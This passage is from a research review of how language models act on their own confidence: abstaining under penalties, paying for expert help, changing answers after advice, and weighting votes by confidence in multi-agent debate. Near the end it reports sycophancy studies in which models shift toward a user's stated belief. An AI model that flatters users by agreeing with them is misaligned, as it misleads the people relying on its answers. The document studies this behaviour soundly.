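The highest waiting penalty, w = 1.5, gives the clearest test because the right choice doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Even if the expert is correct, asking leaves the model with −0.5 points or less, while answering wrongly itself would leave it with 0. Models should therefore never ask, yet the seven models asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, which poor calibration can't explain.

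The responses to smaller changes were also weak, or went the wrong way:

- Raising the waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 percentage points. The actual changes ran from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 14.4, and four models asked at least 12 points more often.
- Raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95%, with no costs, should have increased asking by 42 to 72 points. The actual changes ran from −4.3 to +5.6 points.

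The models' confidence affected their choices. With no waiting cost, they asked for help on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% of those in their most confident tenth.

The wording may explain why models ask for help more often when a cost first appears. In one control, You et al. told the models that asking would not lose them any points. Adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised the rate of asking in five of the seven models, by up to 23 percentage points. Any mention of waiting for an expert may make the option more prominent, whatever the cost.

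A wider test covered 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. It had no fixed fee, and for most models it used only one expert accuracy, 80%. At the highest waiting cost, 28 of the 46 models asked the expert on more than 5% of questions, and 16 asked on more than half. A model was counted only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above the threshold. These counts pool old and new models, so they don't show how the GPT-6 models behaved. Comparisons between models are also rough, because the response format varied and some models answered only 100 questions at each waiting cost.

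### Do models fail to work out the threshold?

These results are hard to reconcile with the four-phase abstention experiment, in which steering a model's confidence changed how often it abstained and models abstained more when given a higher threshold. One possible explanation is that models can compare their confidence with a percentage threshold stated in the prompt, as in the four-phase experiment, but can't work out that threshold from costs, as RiskEval and the paid-help experiments required.

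You et al. found some evidence for this in a task with no questions to answer. The prompt gave the model's own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost of asking, and the model only had to pick the better action. The seven models picked correctly on 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, where always making the same choice would give 50%. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, they picked correctly on 83.4% to 99.7%. They could also identify the larger of two numbers almost every time, so the difficulty lay in calculating expected scores from accuracies and costs.

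But these models had their reasoning switched off and had to reply with a label straight away. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.8 is much easier for a model that can write out the steps, so difficulty with arithmetic is unlikely to explain the results of the reasoning models in RiskEval.

Older models could weigh payoffs well enough in a simple gamble, but often failed to when they also had a question to answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on GPQA questions, with a scoring rule under which a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. The models could never gain by answering, but they refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. When the same payoffs came as a gamble with no question, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

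Wu and colleagues then split the task into three separate calls, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence, and decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8, this raised the average GPQA score from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt hardly helped (−3.43). Separate calls also improved two reasoning models, o3-mini (from −1.74 to −0.52) and DeepSeek-R1 (from −1.41 to −0.23). All of these scores are still below 0, which a model would get by refusing every question. The models explicitly calculated expected values much more often when they made the decision in a separate call.

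Doing the calculation for a model does not solve the problem when the model also has a question to answer. You et al. put the expected score of asking for help directly into the question-answering prompt, and all seven models still asked more often when the first small cost was introduced, by 0.7 to 12.0 points. In another experiment, they gave three models school science questions along with a table showing the model's calibrated confidence and the expected score of asking. In the original version of this task, the table reduced the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points, while unrelated text of the same length reduced it much less. Overall, no model gained more than 0.026 points per question, and one lost 0.265.

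### Is a stated percentage enough?

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the other half of the explanation, that models can apply a percentage once they have it. It used Kalai and colleagues' wording with 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). When the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, the models abstained 5.5 percentage points less, although they should have abstained more.

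Telling these models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" did change their behaviour. At a threshold of 75%, this instruction raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Abstention had little room to rise by then, but it rose by at most 3.4 points even in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the same instruction.

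Moon also gave the model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, so the model only had to compare two percentages. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 0.46. But when Qwen3-14B had to judge its own answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

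So the explanation fails for small models, which often can't apply a percentage either. It may still hold in part for larger ones, since the models in the four-phase experiment and the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to a stated threshold. But their responses were far from exact. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in the four-phase experiment when the threshold was 10%.

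### Which questions and how many

I think the results conflict mainly because the experiments measure different things. Confidence can determine which questions a model declines even when the costs barely affect how many it declines. Models in the paid-help experiments showed both patterns. They asked for help more often when they were less confident, but hardly adjusted to the price or the expert's accuracy. The four-phase experiment also provides much stronger evidence that confidence influences whether models abstain than that they abstain at the right level of confidence.

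The number of questions a model declines seems to depend a good deal on how the prompt offers the option to decline. The four-phase experiment made abstaining a numbered choice, and its Phase 2 prompt urged caution. RiskEval asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged answering. Mohamadi and colleagues doubt that prompt format alone explains the failure, because the failure recurs across models and penalties. Adding RiskEval's penalties to the four-phase prompt, with the same models and questions, would directly test the effect of the prompt.

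Another possibility is that stated confidence is the wrong measure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions might fit its internal confidence better than the number it reports. This could explain some of the regret in RiskEval, but not why a model asks for help when asking is certain to lose points.

### Training a model to respond to costs

Mohamadi and colleagues penalized wrong answers during training instead of stating the penalty in the prompt. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. With Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstention from near zero to 34%.

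Each penalty needed its own trained model. When a single model was trained on a mixture of penalties, with the current one stated in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. This training evidently gave a model a fixed level of caution more easily than it taught the model to adjust its caution to the stated penalty.

You et al. had more success with help that carried a penalty. They fine-tuned three models in three different ways, and regret on new questions fell by 59% to 87%, but the models became less consistent. They compared sets of three conditions in which asking had the same expected score, so the model should have made the same choice each time. The choices differed in 5% to 10% of these sets before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards.

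Some of that earlier consistency came from models making the same choice regardless of the expected score. A model that always asks for help, for example, is perfectly consistent. Two control versions of Qwen3-4B were inconsistent in less than 1% of sets, but they rarely switched between asking and answering as the expected score changed.

### Applying the rule outside the model

If a model reports its confidence but doesn't act on it, ordinary software can withhold the answer whenever the stated confidence is below λ / (1 + λ). Wang and colleagues simulated this with confidence figures they had already collected. The table gives some of their results for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties (λ) of 10 and above. They divided the scores by 1 + λ, so a model that got everything wrong would score between −0.91 and −0.99, and one that always abstained would score 0.

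| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, outside rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The outside rule improved all ten models' scores on this exam, but every model still scored below 0. Most of the gain therefore comes from answering fewer questions rather than from choosing the right ones to answer. GPT-5-nano did best under the rule because its stated confidence was so low that the rule withheld nearly all its answers. Qwen3-Next-Thinking was so overconfident that the rule let many wrong answers through. On GPQA Diamond, with the same penalties, three models scored above 0, the highest at 0.007.

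You et al. tested a rule that decides, in place of the model, when to use help that carries a points penalty. Eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions and could consult Qwen3-32B, which had answered 64% of a development set correctly. The researchers kept both models' answers fixed and changed only which one counted. Averaged over 18 conditions, the rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices.

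That rule used a calibrated confidence for each question. A simpler rule, which used only each model's average accuracy on the development set, did as well, with gains of 0.185 to 0.276. One reason is that the costs alone determine the best choice in seven of the 18 conditions. For example, an expert who is right 64% of the time is never worth 0.8 points. The experiment shows that weighing the costs correctly helps, but gives no evidence that using confidence in individual answers improves the choices further.

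An outside rule also needs well-calibrated confidence. Moon recalibrated P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, on questions with known answers, and then applied a rule to it. At a threshold of 50%, the rule beat the "I abstain" prompt for all 12 model versions when the recalibration used the same kind of questions as the test. At a threshold of 75%, the rule did worse than always abstaining when he recalibrated on one trivia collection, TriviaQA, and tested on another, PopQA.

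A newer model has the same weakness. In a pilot study for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had to choose the correct legal holding (a court's ruling on a point of law) or abstain. When none of the options was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. With a penalty of 9, the formula sets the threshold at 90%, so a typical wrong choice would have passed. A 90% threshold still reduced wrong choices to about the same level as a separate decision model acting as a veto. But the formula gives the right threshold only when the confidence is calibrated, so a developer would need labelled legal questions to find out that 90% was a good choice.

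## How models weigh their own earlier answer and the confidence of other models

Suppose an assistant tells a user it is 90% sure that a museum in Ghent opens on Mondays, and the user replies that another chatbot says it is closed. The assistant's next reply should depend on how sure it was and how reliable the other chatbot is, but not on whether its earlier answer is still visible in the conversation, because rereading that answer adds nothing to what it knows about the museum.

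### Showing or hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The model chose an option, and the researchers measured its confidence from token probabilities, corrected by temperature scaling. A second prompt then repeated the question, gave the model advice from another language model along with that adviser's accuracy (50% to 100%, in steps of 10), and let the model change its answer.

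The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no answer. Combining these options with the six accuracies gives 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy freely.

Researchers couldn't run this experiment on people, because people remember what they chose and how sure they felt. A language model's only record of its earlier answer is in the prompt, so researchers can remove the answer by replacing it with "xx" and still know how confident the model was.

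Gemma changed its answer on 32.5% of trials with the first answer hidden and on 13.1% with it visible. Opposing advice caused most of the changes. When given such advice, Gemma changed its answer on 85.0% of trials with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. With no advice and the answer hidden, the averages imply a rate of about 12%, which comes from random sampling and small differences between the prompts. With the answer visible, Gemma changed its answer only when the adviser disagreed.

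Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on average. Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident the model should have been, starting from its initial confidence and assuming the adviser was as accurate as stated. Their over/underconfidence score is the model's final confidence in its first answer minus this ideal confidence, averaged across trials, so a positive score means overconfidence.

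| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agrees | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | +0.086 |

When the model gets no advice and its earlier answer is hidden, the score is practically zero, so the second prompt does not distort confidence by itself. Showing the model its earlier answer makes it 21 points too confident, even though it gets no new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar effect in people.

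### Too much weight on disagreement

The −0.300 in the table means that opposing advice lowers the model's confidence much more than it should. Take a model that is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time and disagrees. If the model's answer is right, the adviser disagrees with probability 0.3, and if it is wrong, with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule gives

P(first answer right | adviser disagrees) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

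By Bayes' rule, the model should lose 0.17 of its confidence and keep its answer. But with the first answer hidden, Gemma's updates after opposing advice averaged 2.58 times the Bayesian update. An update that large would lower the model's confidence by 0.43, from 0.8 to about 0.37, and switch its answer. After agreeing advice, the ratio was only about 1.1. In the example, Bayes' rule raises the confidence from 0.8 to 0.90, and an update 1.1 times as large would raise it to 0.91.

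This calculation applies an average ratio to a single case, and the ratio can't be the same for every adviser. If an adviser with 100% accuracy disagrees, the Bayesian confidence is 0, so the model can't overreact. The overreaction must therefore be larger than average for some less accurate advisers.

Gemma gave every opposing adviser too much weight. On a question with two options, a model should switch to the adviser's answer only if its confidence in its own answer is below the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not until its confidence reached 0.77 for an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, 0.92 for 60% and 0.96 for 70%. A 50% adviser is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should not have changed anything. Gemma did take the stated accuracy into account, unlike the models in the paid-help experiments, which barely responded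 to it.

Disagreement also had too much effect when the first answer was visible. After subtracting the boost from seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues estimated the ratio at 2.0. The score of +0.086 in that condition is small only because the boost and the overreaction to disagreement offset each other. In the example, confidence would fall by 2.0 × 0.17 and rise by 0.21, ending at about 0.67, close to the correct 0.63. If software dropped the first answer from a long conversation, the model would lose the boost but still overreact to disagreement.

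Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made the models too deferential. They add that deference alone doesn't explain the pattern, because it should lead models to give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement.

### Why the visible answer matters

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model just copies the answer it sees without processing the question again. They used a task that is trivial for the model, picking the even one of two two-digit numbers, and in one condition they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer on 74.5% of trials but its own correct answer on only 8.8%, so it must have processed the question again.

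This rules out simple copying, but not every influence of the visible text. The model still kept an obviously wrong answer on a quarter of the trials, and in some of those the adviser endorsed that answer. A visible answer could well influence the model more on questions where it is unsure than it does here.

The bias might also arise because text in the prompt generally outweighs what the model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the model could answer without knowing any latitudes from training. The model still changed its mind less often when its earlier answer was visible (17.2% of trials) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

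The bias disappeared when the prompt said that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The model then changed the answer about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. The experiment shows that the model's behavior depends on whose answer the prompt says it is, but a drive is only one explanation. The model could also be imitating conversations in which speakers usually stand by what they said.

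GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, were also more likely to keep an answer they could see. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. A statistical model of these effects, fitted to four-option factual questions, also predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics, so the pattern was not limited to geography. But all these models are old, and only one of them reasons before answering.

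The bias may also affect measurements of stated confidence. In the four-phase abstention experiment, Kumaran and colleagues collected confidence ratings with a prompt that presented the answer as one "you previously provided". If that wording makes a model favor the answer more, it causes some of the overconfidence in such ratings.

### When the model's own number stays in the context

Gemma's context included its earlier answer but never a statement of how confident it had been, whereas an assistant that has written "90% sure" has both in its context. Experiments that change only the stated confidence and measure the effect on the model's later decision are hard to find. The closest ones change something else or measure a different outcome.

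*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts with and without a request for confidence on eight tasks. Accuracy stayed the same, although the request slightly shifted the answer probabilities of base models, which have had no chat training. Asking for a number therefore doesn't seem to make answers less accurate, but the comparison doesn't cover decisions made after the answer.

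Text inserted into a model's reasoning can change its decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points and added one sentence, which in one version claimed that the model's second-choice action was correct. This sentence swayed the model less when its current first choice was more probable (a rank correlation of −0.42). Much of that correlation arose because models become more confident as they reason, and controlling for the position in the reasoning shrank it to −0.18. A sentence claiming that an action is correct is also a much stronger intervention than a changed percentage.

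Two other studies examine the reverse, how the wording of a model's reasoning affects its confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that prompting a model to avoid or include certain phrases while it reasons changes its confidence. A model's own hesitations may have less effect. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tracks two models that work with images and text, and finds no systematic drop in confidence after they express doubt. In one of them, Qwen3-VL, confidence moved by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. One trace contained six hesitations and a wrong answer but ended with a confidence of 9 out of 10.

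Models sometimes state a confidence in their reasoning before they give the final one. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found such an earlier statement in about 22% of responses. In the original Qwen3-14B, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in only 0.5% of these responses. The model may be copying its earlier number, or both numbers may come from the same internal state.

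In a version of the model whose training targeted only the final number, that number differed from the earlier one in the context by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases. So the model doesn't always stay close to an earlier number, at least after such training.

The missing experiment would change the first confidence a model states, let the model continue from there, and check whether its final confidence follows the change. Xi and colleagues came close to this while preparing training data for a different method. In one trace, the model wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture and wrote, "My confidence is around 85%". The researchers changed both this number and the final one to 66, then trained a model on the edited text rather than letting the original model continue from the first edit.

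In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics questions to state their confidence as the share of their sampled answers that were correct. The models stated this number either after the answer or before the reasoning. When it came after the answer, the trained models wrote longer solutions with more self-checking on the questions where they went on to state low confidence. The number can't have caused the checks, because the model had not written it yet. When the number came before the reasoning, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. The number could have influenced the reasoning in this case, but so could the separate training that this version received.

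Jang and colleagues also had software respond whenever the model stated confidence of 30% or less, telling it that its confidence score was low and asking it to try a different approach. On the 226 affected questions, the model got about 106 more right on the second attempt than on the first. They didn't compare this with a plain request to try again, so the gain may have nothing to do with mentioning confidence.

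The effect of a model's earlier answers on its confidence over a long conversation depends on how confidence is measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that when models for images and text reasoned and answered repeatedly with their earlier attempts in view, the probability of the answer rose to near certainty after one round, but accuracy did not improve. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) found no such rise in stated confidence when models built on their own answers over five turns. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly less confident. The samples were small, and on factual and technical questions the models started at 98% to 100%, which left little room for a rise.

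*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) found that stated confidence can also increase after a hint that contains no information, apparently just because the conversation has continued.

Even a model that paid attention to its earlier stated confidence might not learn much from it. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed agents through tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

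### Voting by confidence

In ReConcile, different models discuss a question and share their confidence, which serves as a voting weight. According to *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), each model gives an answer and a confidence in every round. The system then averages the confidence behind each answer and selects the answer with the highest average. The discussion continues until all models agree.

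Suppose three agents are asked whether the museum is open on Mondays. Agent A answers "open" with 95% confidence, and agents B and C answer "closed" with 70% confidence each. If the answer with the higher average confidence wins, the result is "open", although only one agent chose it. If the scores are added instead, "closed" wins by 140 to 95. A's answer would still win under addition if B and C's confidence averaged less than 47.5%.

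Whether A should win depends on how often it is right when it says 95%. If all three agents are well calibrated and their errors are independent, A's evidence favours "open" by 19 to 1. B and C each favour "closed" by 7 to 3, or about 5.4 to 1 combined, so the probability that the museum is open is about 78%. But if A is right only 60% of the time when it says 95%, its evidence favours "open" by only 1.5 to 1, and the probability that the museum is closed becomes about 78%.

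Independence is a strong assumption, since agents read each other's arguments and often learned from similar data. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, correct for this when they combine two agents that agree:

c = σ(w × (logit c₁ + logit c₂)), where logit c = ln(c / (1 − c))

Setting w = 1 treats the agents as independent, so two agents at 80% give a combined confidence of 94%. Elahi and colleagues fitted w on questions with known answers, in 120 combinations of models, tasks and methods. The fitted w was below 1 in 118 of them, and its median of 0.65 lowers the combined confidence in this example to 86%. For stated confidence, the correction reduced the calibration error of one of their methods from 0.112 to 0.063. It hardly changes how the system ranks answers by confidence, because it shrinks all the combined scores in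 the same way.

No formula for weighting votes by confidence can help if every agent states the same number. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of identical models debated, and between 78.5% and 95.6% of their confidence scores were exactly 100, depending on the model. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all members gave the same score. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Ministral's average confidence was 98.1%, but its accuracy was 14.4%.

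### Debates that share confidence

In a debate, models see each other's arguments and can revise their answers. Showing them each other's confidence might help them decide which answer to accept. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) tested this with a system called ConfMAD. GPT-4o-mini debated with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 for two rounds after their initial answers. The prompt told the models to pay special attention to the confidence scores and to examine answers with low scores more closely. If the two models still disagreed at the end, the system used the more confident model's answer.

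The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last column, Lin and Hooi used separate questions to recalibrate the stated confidence before showing it to the agents.

| Partner of GPT-4o-mini | Questions | Better model alone | Debate, no scores | Raw stated confidence | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | BIGGSM (arithmetic) | 62.8 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 65.5 |
| | BBH (mixed reasoning) | 71.8 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
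| | MMLU (academic subjects) | 82.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| | MATH (competition problems) | 60.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| Phi-4 | BIGGSM | 76.0 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| | BBH | 71.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| | MMLU | 78.2 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| | MATH | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

Debates with raw scores beat debates without scores in seven of the eight rows, and debates with recalibrated scores beat them in all eight. On arithmetic, though, Phi-4 did better alone than in any of its debates.

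Part of the gain comes from how the system chooses the final answer. With two agents, every disagreement is a tie, and the system without scores broke ties at random. But the individual agents also had better answers by the end of the debate, with Llama's accuracy on BBH rising from 69.3% without scores to 75.0% with recalibrated ones. The agents were therefore revising their answers more sensibly, either because of the scores or because they were told to look harder at doubtful answers.

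Confidence scores can also be higher for the wrong answer. Lin and Hooi examined debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU questions, looking at cases where, after one round, only one agent was right and the agents' scores differed. With uncalibrated token-probability scores, the correct agent had the higher score in only 27 of 99 cases. With recalibrated scores, it did in 100 of 174.

Elahi and colleagues reran ConfMAD with smaller open models and got a much less favourable result. They tested six pairs of models on each of five tasks. The table shows the change in F1, a measure of accuracy, in percentage points compared with the better model in each pair answering alone. ConfMAD and the gated method use stated confidence in this study.

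| Task | Debate, no scores | ConfMAD | Gated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | −4.82 | −5.31 | +0.50 |
| VAST (stance of a text) | −6.02 | −6.16 | −0.57 |
| EZStance (stance of a text) | −8.20 | −7.25 | −0.92 |
| HatEval (hate speech) | −3.25 | −2.77 | +3.40 |
| MMLU | +4.37 | +4.41 | +3.44 |

ConfMAD's results were within one point of ordinary debate's on every task, so the confidence scores made little difference and the debate itself caused most of the gains and losses. Debate helped on MMLU, where questions have a clear answer, and hurt on tasks where the correct label depends partly on interpretation.

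In Elahi and colleagues' gated method, a rule outside the models uses their confidence to choose an answer. The rule keeps each agent's original answer unless the debate has raised that agent's confidence by more than a fitted threshold. If the two resulting answers differ, it picks the one with higher confidence. This avoided the large losses, although ordinary debate was slightly better on MMLU. The gate may work partly because it keeps a good first answer when an agent would otherwise switch too easily, as Gemma did when its adviser disagreed. It also doesn't require any model to interpret a confidence figure, such as "80%", from another model.

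It is unclear whether models react to the confidence score at all. *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study of debates about cause and effect, finds that more confident arguments persuade models more easily, but it doesn't show whether this is because of the score or because those arguments are better. Swapping the scores between arguments would separate the two effects.

Debate also does little to make stated confidence more reliable. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the agents' second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but only at 0.10 with whether they were right.

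### Do agents need training to use the scores?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that agents have to learn both to state calibrated confidence and to use other agents' confidence. They start from an earlier mathematical model of debate in which identical agents count each other's answers, giving each equal weight. In that model, debate can change individual beliefs, but an agent's expected belief in the correct answer is the same after a round as before it.

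Zhu and colleagues prove that this changes when agents weight answers by confidence, provided that more confident answers are more often right. The expected belief in the correct answer then rises from round to round. The teams of agents that nearly always gave a confidence of 100 could hardly meet that condition. The proof also assumes that agents apply the weights, and putting scores in the prompt doesn't guarantee that they will.

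To bring about both conditions, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning. The agents gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers mapped to a number w between 0 and 1. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward for confidence was

z ln w + (1 − z) ln(1 − w)

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent maximizes this reward on average by stating its true chance of being right. The agents earned a further reward for giving the correct answer after reading the other agents' answers and scores.

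Five copies of the trained model then debated for five rounds. On GPQA, which was not part of the training, Llama reached 35.2%, compared with 31.6% for ordinary debate and 29.0% for a majority vote. On many other question sets, the advantage over a majority vote was one percentage point or less.

The trained agents might have done better only because they had practised picking the best of several answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained another version without the confidence reward. When both versions started from the same kind of deliberately varied first answers, the version trained with the reward was more accurate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 1.6 percentage points on average. When the starting answers were not matched, it was less accurate in 5 of the 16, although the paper describes its advantage as consistent across all datasets.

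These results support training with confidence, but they don't show that agents need it, because the main comparison doesn't include a debate in which untrained agents exchange scores. Lin and Hooi ran such debates with larger models and got gains from prompting and recalibration alone. Elahi and colleagues got almost no gain from score sharing with untrained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, which suggests that smaller models may benefit more from training. But the three studies also differ in their tasks and debate rules. A fairer test would put trained and untrained copies of the same model through the same debate, once with the real scores and once with the scores shuffled among the agents.

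## How words of certainty in the input change answers and grades

A user asking about the museum in Ghent might add "I think it's open on Mondays" or "I'm certain it's open on Mondays", and a web page the assistant finds might read "may be closed on Mondays". Gemma's advisers came with a stated accuracy, such as 70%, but in these cases the model has only the wording, which may reflect knowledge, politeness or habit. The same problem arises when a language model grades other models' answers, because some of those answers contain hedges.

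### Certain phrases and wrong answers

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues classified epistemic markers and inserted 50 of them into trivia prompts for OpenAI's models. Each prompt contained a question and the start of an answer, such as "I think it's", for the model to complete.

GPT-3 averaged 47% accuracy across four question sets after weakening phrases and 40% after strengthening phrases. Factive verbs, such as "realize", caused most of the difference. Accuracy averaged 35% after phrases with factive verbs and 47% after those with other verbs. On questions about capital cities, GPT-3 answered correctly only 14% of the time after "We realize it's", but 100% of the time after many other phrases.

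Most hedges still led to less accurate answers than a plain question did. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, GPT-3 was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's", 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 63% with no added phrase. Accuracy reached 66% with "Online says it's", even though no one had looked the answer up online.

Accuracy was unrelated to the phrases' perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model (correlation −0.03), so the differences in accuracy probably don't arise simply because unusual phrases confuse the model. Weakening phrases also did not make the model more confident in the right answer. When it answered correctly, the probability of the correct answer was slightly lower after weakening phrases in three of the four question sets (53% against 55% on TriviaQA). These phrases also spread the rest of the probability more evenly over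 the other candidates, which raised the entropy.

Zhou and colleagues then looked at where such phrases occur in the Pile, a large collection of training text. In its posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appear 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" are more common in answers, with 436 uses per million words compared with 222 in questions. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the answer often soften it to be polite. A model that imitates this text could learn to associate expressions of certainty with people who don't know the answer.

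Percentages gave a similar result, with accuracy usually peaking when the phrase contained a figure between 70% and 90% and dropping at 100%. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" from the Pile, only three expressed complete certainty, while 22 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

The imitation account is plausible, but it rests on a correlation, since nobody changed the training text and retrained the model. Also, factive verbs caused most of the effect, but the phrases in the Stack Exchange count are not factive. The effect of factive verbs may have a simpler explanation. "We realize it's" sounds natural at the start of an apology or a concession but odd before the name of a city. The perplexity test would miss this because it measures how unusual the phrase is, not how naturally an answer follows it.

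Hedges did better than boosters by 7.6 percentage points in GPT-3 and by 2.9 in GPT-4. In Ada, the smallest model, boosters did slightly better. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, found that certain wording did not consistently lower accuracy in text-davinci-003, a model that came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On one question set, accuracy was 58.1% after "It must be" and 58.3% after "I am not sure but it could be". They tested only four phrases, none with a factive verb, which fits the idea that factive verbs caused most of the loss in accuracy.

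Tests of the 50 markers on models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, so the seven-point penalty is best treated as a result about GPT-3. The penalty also applies to words at the start of the model's own answer, which chatbot users rarely write.

### When the user sounds sure

Users more often simply state a belief, and models tend to move toward it. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model agrees to please the user rather than because it has learned something.

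In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested whether models agree more when the user sounds surer. They used 500 items from each of three sources: posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly in a quarrel, pairs of answers to compare, and contested yes/no questions such as "Do video games make kids smarter?" After each item, they added a sentence expressing one of three levels of certainty. For the quarrel posts, the sentences were "I think maybe OP is the asshole" (OP is the post's writer), "I think probably…" and "I'm certain…". Each sentence also had a negative version. The model had to answer with a single token.

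The score compares the two versions:

S = log₁₀ [ (P(agree | positive sentence) + τ) / (P(agree | negative sentence) + τ) ]

P is the share of items on which the model gives the answer the positive sentence suggests, and τ is 0.000001, to prevent division by zero. If a model blames the writer in 60% of quarrels after the positive sentence and 30% after the negative one, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of 0 means the sentence made no overall difference.

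The table gives the scores for plain statements on two of the three sources.

| Model | Quarrels, "maybe" | "probably" | "certain" | Debates, "might" | "probably" | "certainly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 1.55 | 1.03 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
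| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
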